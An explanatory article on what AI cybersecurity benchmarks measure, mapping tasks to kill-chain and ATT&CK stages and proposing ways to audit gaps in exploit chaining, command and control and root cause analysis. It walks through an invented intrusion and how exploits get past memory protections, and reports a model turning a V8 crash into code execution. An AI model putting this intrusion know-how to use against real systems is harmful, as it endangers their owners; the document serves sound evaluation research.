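# What cybersecurity benchmarks for AI leave out: exploit chaining, command and control, and root cause analysis in whole projects

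## The stages of attack and defence, and the kinds of test used on AI

A cybersecurity benchmark for AI is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure how well an AI system attacks or defends computers. The system is usually a large language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and access to a test environment. AI developers and governments treat the scores as evidence of how much a model would help attackers or defenders.

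Attacking an organisation and defending one both take many kinds of work, and a benchmark covers only the kinds its designers wrote tasks for. A stage of attack or defence that no task tests is a coverage gap. To find these gaps, an evaluator needs a list of stages to compare with the benchmark's tasks. The two most widely used lists of attack stages come from Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

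### One intrusion in seven stages

Lockheed Martin's cyber kill chain lists seven stages of an attack in a fixed order. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) adapted the idea from American military targeting doctrine, in which a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process.

In an invented example, an attacker wants the client files of a land surveying firm with thirty staff. During reconnaissance, the attacker reads the firm's website and learns that one bookkeeper handles all the invoices. Weaponization is building the thing to send, here a fake invoice that combines a remote access program with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In the delivery stage, the attacker emails the invoice to the bookkeeper. Exploitation happens when the bookkeeper opens it and a flaw in an out-of-date document reader lets the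 attacker's code run. During installation, that code puts the remote access program on the bookkeeper's laptop and sets it to start whenever the laptop does.

The program then contacts a server on the internet, which lets the attacker send the laptop instructions and read the replies. This communication, which an attacker uses to direct compromised machines, is called command and control, or C2. In the seventh stage, actions on objectives, the attacker does what they broke in to do. They look around the network, find a saved password on the laptop, use it to log in to the file server, and copy the client files out.

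Persistence means keeping access to a machine through restarts, password changes and clean-up. The surveyors' intruder has limited persistence, since the program survives a restart but would not survive a wiped disk. The move from the laptop to the file server is called lateral movement. Post-exploitation means everything after the first foothold, which here includes the installed program, the C2 connection and the whole last stage.

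Hutchins and colleagues, writing for defenders, argued that an intruder has to get through every stage, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion. By the same logic, an AI model that is excellent at exploitation but very poor at command and control cannot complete an intrusion unless a person does that part for it.

### The same intrusion in ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacker behaviour, compiled mainly from public reports of real incidents. Its basic entries are techniques, the methods attackers use, and MITRE groups these under tactics, the goals they serve. In an example from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, obtaining credentials is the tactic and dumping them from a machine is a technique.

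The current release, version 20 of 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older papers and an earlier listing by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense count 14 tactics. The number rose on 28 April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the tools that defenders rely on). Coverage reported out of 14 tactics, such as 12 of 14, is therefore not directly comparable with coverage reported out of 15.

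With MITRE's one-line definitions, the break-in at the surveyors' looks like this:

| What happened | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker reads the firm's website | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| The attacker rents a server and prepares the fake invoice | Weaponization | Resource Development |
| The email arrives | Delivery | Initial Access |
| The attacker's code runs on the laptop | Exploitation | Execution |
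| The remote access program starts with the laptop | Installation | Persistence |
| The program passes for printer software | Installation | Stealth |
| The laptop takes instructions from the attacker's server | Command and control | Command and Control |
| The attacker looks round the network | Actions on objectives | Discovery |
| The attacker finds a saved password | Actions on objectives | Credential Access |
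| The attacker logs in to the file server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| The attacker gathers the client files | Actions on objectives | Collection |
| The files leave the network | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

Three tactics do not appear: Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions), Defense Impairment, and Impact (disrupting or destroying systems and data). The rows follow the order of the story. MITRE states that ATT&CK's tactics are unordered, and that a single intrusion may not include them all, because an attacker's goals change as the operation goes on. After reaching the file server, this attacker might well look round again, find another password and move to a third machine, which would mean returning to Discovery, Credential Access and Lateral Movement. Portland State University's course page *Adversary Models* sensibly uses the kill chain to describe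 the overall course of an intrusion and ATT&CK to label each thing the intruder did.

The two lists also divide an attack at different points. Five rows of the table fall under one kill chain stage, actions on objectives, so a benchmark could fairly claim to cover that stage while testing only one of the five. The boundaries also vary between papers. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) fits ATT&CK's tactics into the kill chain's steps and puts privilege escalation and credential access under command and control (C2). ATT&CK itself defines C2 much more narrowly, as communicating with systems under the attacker's control, often by imitating normal traffic to avoid notice. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, repeats this definition in *Credential Access (TA0006)*. A task about raising one's permissions therefore counts as C2 under the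 paper's grouping but not under ATT&CK's definition.

An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities or partial footholds in one target to produce an effect that none gives alone. Each link supplies something the next one needs. For example, one flaw in a web shop might let a stranger store a file on the server, and another might make the server run it. Together, they would give the stranger control of the server. *ChainAgent* (2026) studied real chains in web applications and found that some links are features working as intended rather than flaws, which the attacker uses for a new purpose.

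An attack chain is a longer sequence of dependent steps across stages and machines, such as the whole route from the fake invoice to the stolen client files. That route includes only one software vulnerability, in the document reader. The other steps rely on a persuasive email, a saved password and the attacker's patience.

### The defender's five steps

Guo and colleagues divide defence into five steps. Proactive testing means looking for weaknesses before an attacker does. The surveyors might hire a penetration tester, who attacks the network with permission, and the maker of the document reader might search its own code for flaws. Attack detection means noticing malicious software or network traffic. A monitor might detect the laptop connecting to an unfamiliar server at three in the morning.

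Guo and colleagues put three activities in the next stage, triage and forensics. The first is writing a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows a vulnerability can be triggered, without necessarily giving an attacker anything useful. The second is reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. The third is root cause analysis, explaining why a flaw or an incident arose, as opposed to where its symptom appeared. Suppose the document reader crashes while drawing a page because a different function earlier accepted a false length for an image. The symptom appears in the drawing code, but the root cause is the missing length check in the other function.

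How hard a root cause is to find depends on what the analyst starts with. An analyst working at project level receives the program's whole code base, with no hint about which function is at fault. Finding the cause is much easier for an analyst who receives only the faulty function.

Incidents have root causes too. If an alarm goes off on the surveyors' file server, the cause is on the bookkeeper's laptop. Hutchins and colleagues observe that an analyst who detects an intrusion at a late stage can assume the earlier stages succeeded and must reconstruct them. The analyst needs to know how the invoice got in to block the next one.

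The last two steps are developing the fix and deploying it. Deployment can be slow because staff have to test a patch and resolve its conflicts with other software. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. Their scheme fits software flaws better than live break-ins. They discuss security operations centres, the teams that investigate and respond to alerts, under a separate heading, but note the overlap with triage and forensics.

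### What the tests look like

The easiest tests to run are question sets, which give the AI no computer to attack or defend. In CTIBench, one of the benchmarks that Guo and colleagues survey, the AI reads a description of an attack and must name the category of software weakness or the attack technique involved. Its answer is scored on whether it matches the recorded one. When a question has no single right answer, as with many about reconnaissance, designers often use another language model to judge the response. Guo and colleagues reasonably object that such questions do not test whether a model can carry out an attack.

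Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, finds that hands-on tests share four components: an isolated target, inputs that set the difficulty, tools, and a grader. The simplest hands-on tests are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained security puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Cybench uses 40 CTFs from four competitions for human hackers. The AI receives a goal, some files and, in some tasks, a server to attack. It runs commands inside a container, an isolated software environment, and submits a string, which scores 1 if it matches the flag and 0 otherwise.

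An all-or-nothing score doesn't show how far a failed attempt got, so Cybench's designers also broke the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, point out that these questions guide the AI, which changes the performance they are meant to measure.

Other tests start from vulnerabilities in real software. CyberGym, as Yan describes it, tests whether an AI can reproduce 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main setting, the AI receives a description of the flaw and the code base from before the fix, which averages about 390,000 lines in 1,117 files. It must produce a proof of concept (PoC) that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The program is built with a sanitizer, a checking tool that forces a crash when the program misuses memory.

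CyberGym gives the AI the whole code base, but its main setting does not fully test project-level work. In that setting the AI also receives a description of the flaw, and CyberGym excludes descriptions that lack information about the flaw's location and root cause. The AI therefore starts with much of what an analyst would have to discover. Only the hardest setting withholds the description, to imitate a zero-day, a flaw with no public description or patch yet.

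According to *ExploitBench* (2026), researchers regard crash detection as a low bar, and turning an input that triggers a flaw into a working exploit is a separate skill. ExploitGym tests that skill on 898 real vulnerabilities. The AI receives the vulnerable code, a description and a PoC that already triggers the flaw, and must develop an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Yan explains that the AI shows it has succeeded by retrieving a flag that only such code can reach. Because an AI might still get the flag through an unrelated weakness, ExploitGym used two language models to check the transcripts for this.

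Exploitation tests still cover one vulnerability at a time. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, treats tests on known vulnerabilities as a complement to end-to-end tests, too narrow to show how well an AI can plan a whole attack. To test that planning, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines where they can run and score an attack or a defence.

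One such range is The Last Ones, from the UK AI Security Institute, which imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test. The AI receives a standard kit of hacking tools and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering. These steps fall into nine milestones, and the score reflects how many the AI reaches. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

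### Why the easily checked tasks came first

Scoring requires only checking whether a flag matches or a program crashes, so nobody has to read the AI's work. The raw material was also already available, since hacking competitions had produced years of puzzles and OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically finding bugs in open-source software, had a large stock of flaws with their fixes. In Happe and Cito's review of research papers, with a cut-off of May 2025, all but two papers used single machines as targets.

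They trace this partly to reproducibility. A good test should give stable results when someone runs it again, so designers tend towards single-step tasks that they can score separately. They often split an attack chain into such tasks deliberately, to study each step, but the results then don't show whether the AI could have planned the whole sequence.

Tests on networks tend to give unstable results. Happe and Cito note that real exploits can fail by chance, or crash the target, which removes it from the rest of the attack. Users log in and out, scheduled jobs start and stop, and security software reacts to what the intruder does. Competitions in which teams attack each other while defending their own systems capture some of this, but they are complex to organise.

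Building targets is slow even without these complications. Yan reports that each of the 40 web application vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench took someone between 5 and 24 hours to reproduce and package. Each of those targets is one application with its supporting services, while a range needs many machines that depend on one another in the right way.

Some stages also have no obvious point at which to check the result. To test persistence, an evaluator has to restart the machine, change the passwords, attempt a clean-up and then check whether the attacker still has access. To test whether C2 traffic escapes notice, the evaluator needs a network with monitoring that could detect it. Guo and colleagues found very little benchmark coverage of either in April 2025.

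Root cause analysis poses a different problem because people can disagree about the answer. Guo and colleagues knew of no public benchmark for it at the time, which they attributed to the difficulty of determining ground truth. When one function passes on a bad value and another fails to check it, two competent engineers may blame different lines. They suggested crowdsourcing explanations for vulnerabilities that anyone can reproduce, which takes much more work than checking for a crash.

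## How to find which stages a benchmark leaves out

In February 2026, Zhuo, Ding and two colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should build their own AI attackers and study them in closed test environments. Defenders would then need to measure what these attackers can do, and the researchers thought existing benchmarks were not good enough for that. They wrote that benchmarks left out exploit chaining and command and control (C2) on the attack side, and project-level vulnerability detection and root cause analysis on the defence side.

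Zhuo and colleagues' evidence is a table of 11 benchmarks with the best score on each. It groups them under five capabilities: attack generation, CTFs, vulnerability detection, PoC generation and patching. The scores range from 0.2% on SeCodePLT, listed under attack generation, to 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which mostly tests fixing ordinary software bugs. The table has no column for attack stages, and they do not explain how they checked which stages the tasks contain.

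Readers can still check parts of the claim against the table. None of the five capabilities is root cause analysis, which fits what Guo and colleagues found a year earlier. Project-level detection is less clear-cut. Zhuo and colleagues list CyberGym under PoC generation, but they note that it gives the AI a whole project without marking the vulnerable functions. The AI must therefore also locate the flaw, usually with a description to help it.

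The claim about C2 is too strong. In February 2026 it would have been accurate to say that C2 was "hardly covered", because Guo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the simulated network attack in SeCodePLT, which is in the table, includes C2. Wenbo Guo is an author of both papers.

### Which gaps labels can find

C2 is one of ATT&CK's tactics, so an evaluator can check whether a benchmark covers it by labelling each task with the tactics it involves and counting the C2 labels. Counting labels won't find exploit chaining, because chaining is a relation between flaws, not a tactic. In the web shop whose two flaws together give a stranger control of the server, both flaws would probably be labelled Initial Access. Two unrelated flaws in separate puzzles could get the same labels.

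To check for exploit chaining, the evaluator has to work out whether the attacker in each task could still reach the goal if one of the flaws were repaired. If so, the task doesn't require a chain, even though an AI might use one. If repairing any one of the flaws would put the goal out of reach, the task requires a chain. The benchmark's coverage of exploit chaining is the share of its tasks that require a chain. *ChainAgent* found that some links in real chains are features working as intended, so the evaluator should try removing those as well.

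Loose wording also makes it harder to tell which stages a benchmark leaves out. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and security, uses "chained vulnerability execution" for a coordinated series of attack actions across a network. Such a series is an attack chain and, like the intrusion at the land surveyors', may contain no exploit chain.

ATT&CK labels won't reveal the two defensive gaps either, because ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do and has no entry for root cause analysis. An evaluator would need a list of defensive work, such as the five steps of Guo and colleagues. To find the project-level tasks, the evaluator should record whether the AI starts each task with one function, one file or the whole code base, and any description or hint it receives.

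### Carrying out the audit

An evaluator auditing a benchmark first chooses whether to label whole tasks, the steps within each task, or the ATT&CK techniques that the tasks call for. This choice changes the result. For example, a benchmark might have ten tasks, of which nine are puzzles that each need a single exploit and the tenth is the whole intrusion at the surveyors', which has twelve steps, including one for C2. An evaluator who counts tasks would find C2 in one of ten, or 10%, while one who counts steps would find it in one of 21, or about 5%. Someone who counts techniques would find that the benchmark tests only one of ATT&CK's many methods of C2. Steps are usually the most informative unit for a cyber range, where one task can involve most of the tactics.

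Pooling very different tests makes the shares misleading. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combined existing benchmarks with some new ones and grouped them by format, such as CTFs, cyber ranges and knowledge questions. The suite has roughly 14,500 knowledge questions and only 117 standalone CTF tasks, so shares computed over the whole collection would mostly describe the knowledge questions.

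The evaluator then needs a rule for assigning labels, because many actions serve more than one goal. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) uses attack scenarios sorted by tactic. It puts data theft over a C2 channel under exfiltration, and it puts a reverse tunnel, in which the compromised machine opens a connection back to the attacker, under persistence. Both choices are defensible, but another evaluator might well label either one C2. Zhuo and colleagues give phishing emails as an example of reconnaissance, whereas the surveyors' fake invoice belongs to the delivery stage of the kill chain and to Initial Access in ATT&CK. The simplest rule is to allow several labels for each step and record the reason for each.

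A benchmark tests a stage only if the AI has to perform it. If the harness gives the AI a working connection to a compromised machine, command and control takes place during the task but the benchmark doesn't test it.

An audit of attack stages should record a zero only where someone checked for a stage and didn't find it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) is a good model, although it audits cybersecurity benchmarks for faults in the testing process, not for attack stages. It checked all 120 combinations of benchmark and failure type and found 34 failures, so a blank in its results means that the failure was absent. An audit of attack stages could use a separate mark for tasks that nobody was able to inspect.

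The evaluator has to say whether the shares are percentages of tasks or of labels. Shares of tasks can add up to more than 100%, since one task may have several labels. If the evaluator divides by the number of labels instead, the total is always 100%, but long tasks count for more than short ones because they have more labels. For small benchmarks, the evaluator should also report raw counts, because one task is about 7% of a set of 15.

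A second person should label the same tasks without seeing the first person's answers. This takes a lot of work. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), which annotates reports of attacks with ATT&CK techniques, called it impractical to have several experts relabel the whole dataset and used language models instead. Relabelling only a sample takes less work. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for attacks on language models, had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks. Its classification of the attack's target matched the original in 94.5% of cases, and the main gaps in coverage did not change.

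High overall agreement can hide a problem with a rare label. If 5 tasks in 100 involve C2 and the second labeller misses all of them, the two people still agree about C2 on 95 tasks, so the evaluator should report agreement separately for each tactic. If a language model assigned the original labels, a second language model is a weaker check than a person because both models may make the same mistakes.

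Finally, the evaluator should publish the mapping task by task, so that others can correct and use it. *CRAKEN* (2025), which introduced an AI agent for solving CTFs, took its labels for the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench from an earlier paper and broke down its results by technique. One version of the agent solved 7 of the 36 tasks labelled Exploitation for Client Execution and 5 of the 16 labelled Unsecured Credentials. A benchmark's designers can also do the mapping themselves, as in *CritBench* (2026), which tests attacks on digital electricity substations and maps its 81 tasks to ATT&CK's separate catalogue for industrial systems.

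A published mapping should state which version of ATT&CK it uses. MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, so anyone updating an older mapping has to reread each task labeled Defense Evasion and decide which of the two new labels fits.

### Six benchmarks and 14 tactics

Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues applied much of this procedure to six benchmarks of automated penetration testing in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025). *SoK* (2020) had already compared programs that imitate attackers, looking at which tactics and techniques each program could reproduce, but Missotten and colleagues knew of no earlier work that compared AI benchmarks in this way.

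Three of the six benchmarks consist mostly of tasks on single machines. These are NYU CTF Bench, AI-Pentest-Benchmark and 3CB (the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark), which is built around ATT&CK. The other three use networks. GoAD is a deliberately vulnerable Windows network on which Happe and Cito tested language models. AutoAttacker is an AI agent whose developers built a small network to test it on. MHBench has ten networks of 25 to 50 machines each, none of them running Windows.

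For five of the benchmarks, Missotten and colleagues could use tactics, techniques or similar concepts that the designers had already specified. MHBench's designers had published neither labels nor code, so Missotten and colleagues worked from the descriptions in its paper. They put their data online but don't report whether a second person checked the labels. They describe each percentage as a share of tasks, but every row of their matrix adds up to 100%, so the figures must be shares of labels unless every task has exactly one label.

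The table below gives the shares for three of the 14 tactics, and then the totals for two groups of tactics that Missotten and colleagues defined. The post-compromise total also includes Persistence and Lateral Movement. The last column covers the tactics in neither group, including C2.

| Benchmark | Persistence | Lateral Movement | C2 | Initial compromise | Post-compromise | Neither group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
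| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 11% | 0% | 3% | 7% | 25% | 68% |
| 3CB | 7% | 7% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| GoAD | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| AutoAttacker | 11% | 6% | 0% | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| MHBench | 0% | 11% | 0% | 17% | 42% | 41% |

C2 is absent from four benchmarks and makes up 3% of NYU CTF Bench and 7% of 3CB. The 3CB figure is almost certainly one task, because Xu and colleagues count 15 tasks in the benchmark and the percentages in its row fit 15 labels, with one or two for each tactic it covers. If a second labeller assigned that task to another tactic, 3CB would have no C2 tasks.

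MHBench's zero for command and control (C2) may be misleading. An attacker who breaks into one machine after another has to direct them somehow, so some form of C2 probably takes place in MHBench's networks. The designers may not have described it, or the harness may have handled it.

The 11% for persistence in NYU CTF Bench looks too high. Missotten and colleagues suspect that these labels describe how the puzzles work and have little to do with keeping access to a company's network. The mapping in *CRAKEN* suggests how that could happen. It puts 24 tasks under Hijack Execution Flow, a technique that ATT&CK has long listed under persistence, among other tactics. In ATT&CK, it means getting an operating system to run the attacker's program, for example by loading it in place of a legitimate one. In a CTF, hijacking execution usually means making a single program jump to the wrong instruction,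 and the effect lasts only until that program exits.

Initial compromise is the sum of the Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access columns. For AI-Pentest-Benchmark, these are 47%, 1% and 21%, which total 69%. For MHBench, they are 11%, 0% and 6%, which total 17%. Post-compromise is the sum of the Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Collection columns. For AI-Pentest-Benchmark, the total is 15%, all from Privilege Escalation. For MHBench, the columns are 0%, 21%, 11% and 10%, which total 42%.

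Missotten and colleagues conclude from these totals that benchmarks give too little weight to what happens after the break-in. But their post-compromise group leaves out C2, Discovery, Credential Access, Exfiltration, Impact, Execution and Defense Evasion. They reason that these tactics typically begin at or shortly after the break-in and can recur throughout an intrusion, so they don't depend on a long stay in the network.

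The choice of which tactics count as post-compromise has a large effect on GoAD. Its post-compromise share is only 10%, although Missotten and colleagues describe it as suited to post-exploitation, because Discovery and Credential Access account for 80% of its labels. Counting Discovery, Credential Access, C2, Exfiltration and Impact as post-compromise would raise GoAD's share to 90% and MHBench's to 80%, but AI-Pentest-Benchmark's to only 22%. These figures are rough, since some discovery happens before the attacker has a foothold. They suggest that the finding of a low post-compromise share is secure for AI-Pentest-Benchmark and much less so for the network-based benchmarks. The zeros for C2 are the same under either grouping.

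### The same labels under the kill chain

Guo and colleagues had audited the attack side across the whole field earlier in 2025. For each stage of an attack, they recorded how much of it benchmarks covered, how they scored it, and whether the tests changed over time. Only vulnerability exploitation came out well. For the stages from delivery onwards, most benchmarks asked the AI text questions instead of having it carry out an attack. Guo and colleagues named two that ran parts of these stages for real, SeCodePLT and AutoPenBench (a set of penetration testing tasks). They listed no scoring method for persistence or evasion.

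An audit of this kind can establish whether any benchmark tests a stage, while the matrix by Missotten and colleagues shows how much weight a benchmark gives each tactic. Both show little coverage of the later stages. But Guo and colleagues define C2 more broadly than the matrix does, including privilege escalation and credential access. Adding those two tactics to C2 in the matrix brings its weight to 22% for AI-Pentest-Benchmark and AutoAttacker, 27% for 3CB, 28% for MHBench, 31% for NYU CTF Bench and 40% for GoAD. Under ATT&CK's definition, it is no more than 7% for any of them. An evaluator should therefore check which definition a benchmark's designers used before accepting that it covers C2.

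### Comparisons from 2026

Several works from 2026 compare cyber benchmarks, but they don't extend the tactic-by-tactic mapping to newer ones such as CyberGym and ExploitGym. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) catalogues benchmarks by task type and relevance to risk assessment. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares benchmarks' tasks, sizes and results, but warns that the results are not directly comparable because the tasks, harnesses and definitions of success differ.

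The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts benchmarks by type, which can mislead. It lists NYU CTF Bench under "offense lifecycle", yet the matrix by Missotten and colleagues has zeros for that benchmark under Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. The survey also reports 100% coverage for 3CB, but it defines coverage as the range of tasks a model solves, so a benchmark that leaves out half the attack can still show 100%.

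*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to a coverage audit. Its comparison of benchmarks has separate columns for exploiting web applications and for post-exploitation. It marks the tests for two AI penetration testers, PentestGPT and XBOW, as lacking post-exploitation. It gives Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitGym no marks in either column, on the grounds that they aren't designed to evaluate whole attacks. Because the comparison has a single column for everything after the foothold, it can't show whether a benchmark includes command and control or persistence.

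Liu and colleagues made this comparison to introduce their own benchmark, which does well in every column. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise introduces a test of persistence by observing that most benchmarks stop once the AI reaches an initial objective. Both observations are fair, but designers have an obvious reason to choose columns that match what they have just built. An audit by someone without a benchmark to promote would be more convincing.

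### Difficulty and dependence

Even an accurate label doesn't indicate how hard the task is. A persistence task could require getting a program to survive one restart, or keeping access while an experienced administrator tries to remove it. *CritBench* addresses this by showing which tactics appear at each level of difficulty. Discovery and collection dominate its easier levels, while impact and evasion appear in the harder ones. A model could therefore get a respectable overall score mainly by looking around the substation's network and gathering data. It also helps to report results by stage, as Google DeepMind did in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025).

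Labels also don't show whether one step depends on another. AutoAttacker's tasks include persistence, but Missotten and colleagues found the tasks relatively isolated, with no good route from the machine where the AI has gained persistence to the rest of the network. Suppose an AI succeeds at each of twelve separate tasks 90% of the time. If it had to complete them in sequence, with no retries and an independent chance of failure at each step, it would finish only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

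Separate tasks can't measure two effects that can occur in real sequences. A capable AI might recover from a failed step. It might also find a password early on, but forget it or fail to see its value by the time it reaches the machine that the password opens. Missotten and colleagues give an example much like this.

One step can also depend on another within a single tactic. Chen and colleagues score persistence on six levels, and an AI gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. In the standard harness, the model GLM-5.2 wrote a valid script or configuration file in 58.6% of tasks but got the operating system to register one in only 43.3%. An evaluator who labels by tactic would call both steps persistence.

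An evaluator who analyzes a benchmark step by step can record dependence with little extra work by noting which earlier steps each step needs. The longest chain of dependent steps then shows how much planning the benchmark requires. The number of machines in each scenario is also worth recording. 3CB averages about one, which leaves little room for lateral movement, even if a task is labeled that way.

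### How much of each stage is enough

Equal coverage of every tactic is a poor target. 3CB comes close, with one or two tasks for each of 13 of the 14 tactics, but one task gives very little evidence about a tactic. Missotten and colleagues want benchmarks to give most weight to the tactics on which attackers spend most effort, and they say attackers spend roughly 80% of their time on lateral movement.

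That figure comes from a 2016 white paper by Smokescreen Technologies, a security vendor. Missotten and colleagues note in their references that the white paper's web address no longer works, so readers cannot easily check how the company measured attackers' time. The figure is too weak a basis for deciding how many tasks a benchmark should devote to each stage.

They also cite more recent industry figures. In 2023, attackers took an average of five days to exploit a vulnerability after its patch was released. In 2024, the median intruder went undetected for 11 days. These figures make it plausible that intruders spend longer inside a network than getting into it, but they don't measure effort. A particular attacker may have done nothing during the five days, and an intruder may sit idle for much of the 11. The median time undetected has also fallen sharply, from 205 days in 2014, so a breakdown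 of attackers' time from 2016 might no longer hold even if the vendor measured it well.

Weighting stages by time is also wrong for some purposes. If an intruder has to get through every stage, as Hutchins and colleagues argued, then failing at a stage that takes ten minutes can stop the whole attack. An experienced attacker might set up command and control quickly, but an AI might still fail at it.

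Designers can take their weights from real incidents instead. Zhuo and colleagues propose collecting real attacks that concentrate on different steps, turning them into playbooks and building simulated systems around those. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for investigating break-ins, similarly models the attack stages and techniques in its ten scenarios on the pattern its designers found in 372 compromised cloud machines.

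Incident data are also biased, because they include only the intrusions that someone noticed, and published reports cover only those that someone chose to write up. But C2 is much more prominent in incident data than in the benchmarks. In the reports behind *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, C2 has the third most entries of any tactic, after Stealth and Initial Access and just ahead of Execution.

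## Testing whether AI can combine flaws in a single target

Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. In the earlier example, the surveyors' document reader accepts a false length for an image. A fake invoice that exploits this might make the program write image data past the space reserved for it, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. The program would probably crash, and the bookkeeper would reopen it and keep working.

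To run code on the laptop, the attacker has to choose what the stray data overwrites, and modern software has several protections against that. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't know where anything is. A stack canary is a secret value that the program stores next to sensitive data and checks later, shutting down if the value has changed. A sandbox restricts what a program or one of its components can reach, so an attacker who controls it still can't touch the rest of the machine.

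Getting through these layers often takes several flaws or partial capabilities, used in the right order. An attacker might use one flaw to learn where the reader keeps its data, another to change that data, and another to get out of the sandbox. The attacker must locate the data before changing it, and must control something inside the sandbox before escaping it. Sometimes a single flaw supplies more than one of these capabilities.

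### The ladder from trigger to exploit chain

A test can stop at any point in this work. The easiest tests require the AI only to trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the program. Harder ones require it to gain a limited capability, such as reading a small region of memory that should be out of reach. Tests that require the AI to run code of its own choosing or cross a protection boundary, such as a sandbox, are harder still. The hardest tests require it to combine separate flaws into an exploit chain.

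An attacker can run code before or after crossing a boundary. V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, confines its data to a memory sandbox, which an attacker normally has to escape before running code. Someone attacking the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can often already run code as an ordinary user and wants to cross into the kernel to gain full permissions.

Four benchmarks that evaluators often cite sit at different heights on this ladder:

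| Benchmark | Tasks | What the AI starts with | Protections | Check for success | Highest demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Code base and description of the flaw | Not tested | Crash before the fix and none after it | Trigger the flaw |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Running web application, with or without a description | No added defences described | Any one of eight harmful outcomes | Varies with the outcome |
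| ExploitGym | 898, later 869 | Code base, description and triggering input | Off in the main test, on in a second one | Hidden flag, then AI judges | Run unauthorised code |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Code base, description and patch | On | Automatic checks of 16 capabilities | Leave V8's sandbox and run code |

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately tests only the lowest level of attack, crashing a program, because a sanitizer can detect crashes reliably. But the sanitizer also stops the program at the first memory error, before an attacker could use the error. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reused many of CyberGym's programs and had to rebuild them without sanitizers to make exploitation possible.

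A pass on CVE-Bench doesn't show whether the AI needed one step or several. According to Yan, an AI passes if it makes the application stop responding, logs in as an administrator, or extracts data from a protected table. These outcomes need very different amounts of control, but they count the same in the score. Some real attacks on web applications do chain several steps, as *ChainAgent* shows, so *ExploitBench* is too sweeping when it describes such attacks as essentially a single step.

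ExploitGym requires the AI to build one capability on another. Its tasks cover 520 ordinary programs, 185 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. In one V8 task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started with a five-line input that crashed a debugging version of the engine but produced only a harmless error on the normal version. The model worked out the cause of the crash, found a way to read memory just outside the permitted area, extended that to reading anywhere in the program's memory, and eventually ran code. It could no longer run code when Wang and colleagues switched the protections back on.

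ExploitBench divides the progression from reaching the faulty lines to running code into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Its grader tests most of the higher capabilities with a new challenge each time, for example by hiding a random number in memory and checking whether the AI's exploit can read it. It repeats each challenge three times with different memory layouts, and the AI gets credit only if it succeeds every time.

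### The missing demand for separate flaws

ExploitGym and ExploitBench, both from May 2026, partly filled the gap in exploit chaining that Zhuo and colleagues had pointed out in February, because tasks in both benchmarks require the AI to combine partial capabilities. But each task starts from one known flaw, and none of the four benchmarks is designed to test whether an AI can combine several flaws.

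Benchmarks come closest to testing whether AI can combine flaws when the target's protections are on. Wang and colleagues found that agents that got past V8's sandbox did so using already known weaknesses in it. Those exploits did combine the supplied flaw with a weakness in the sandbox, although the AI could have learned about the sandbox weakness from published work.

CyberGym's method of rerunning an input after a repair could automate the check for exploit chains described earlier. If a target has three flaws, an evaluator would rerun a successful exploit on three more versions of the target, each with a different flaw repaired. If the exploit fails on all three versions, it needed every flaw. The target might still have an easier route to exploit, as large programs tend to.

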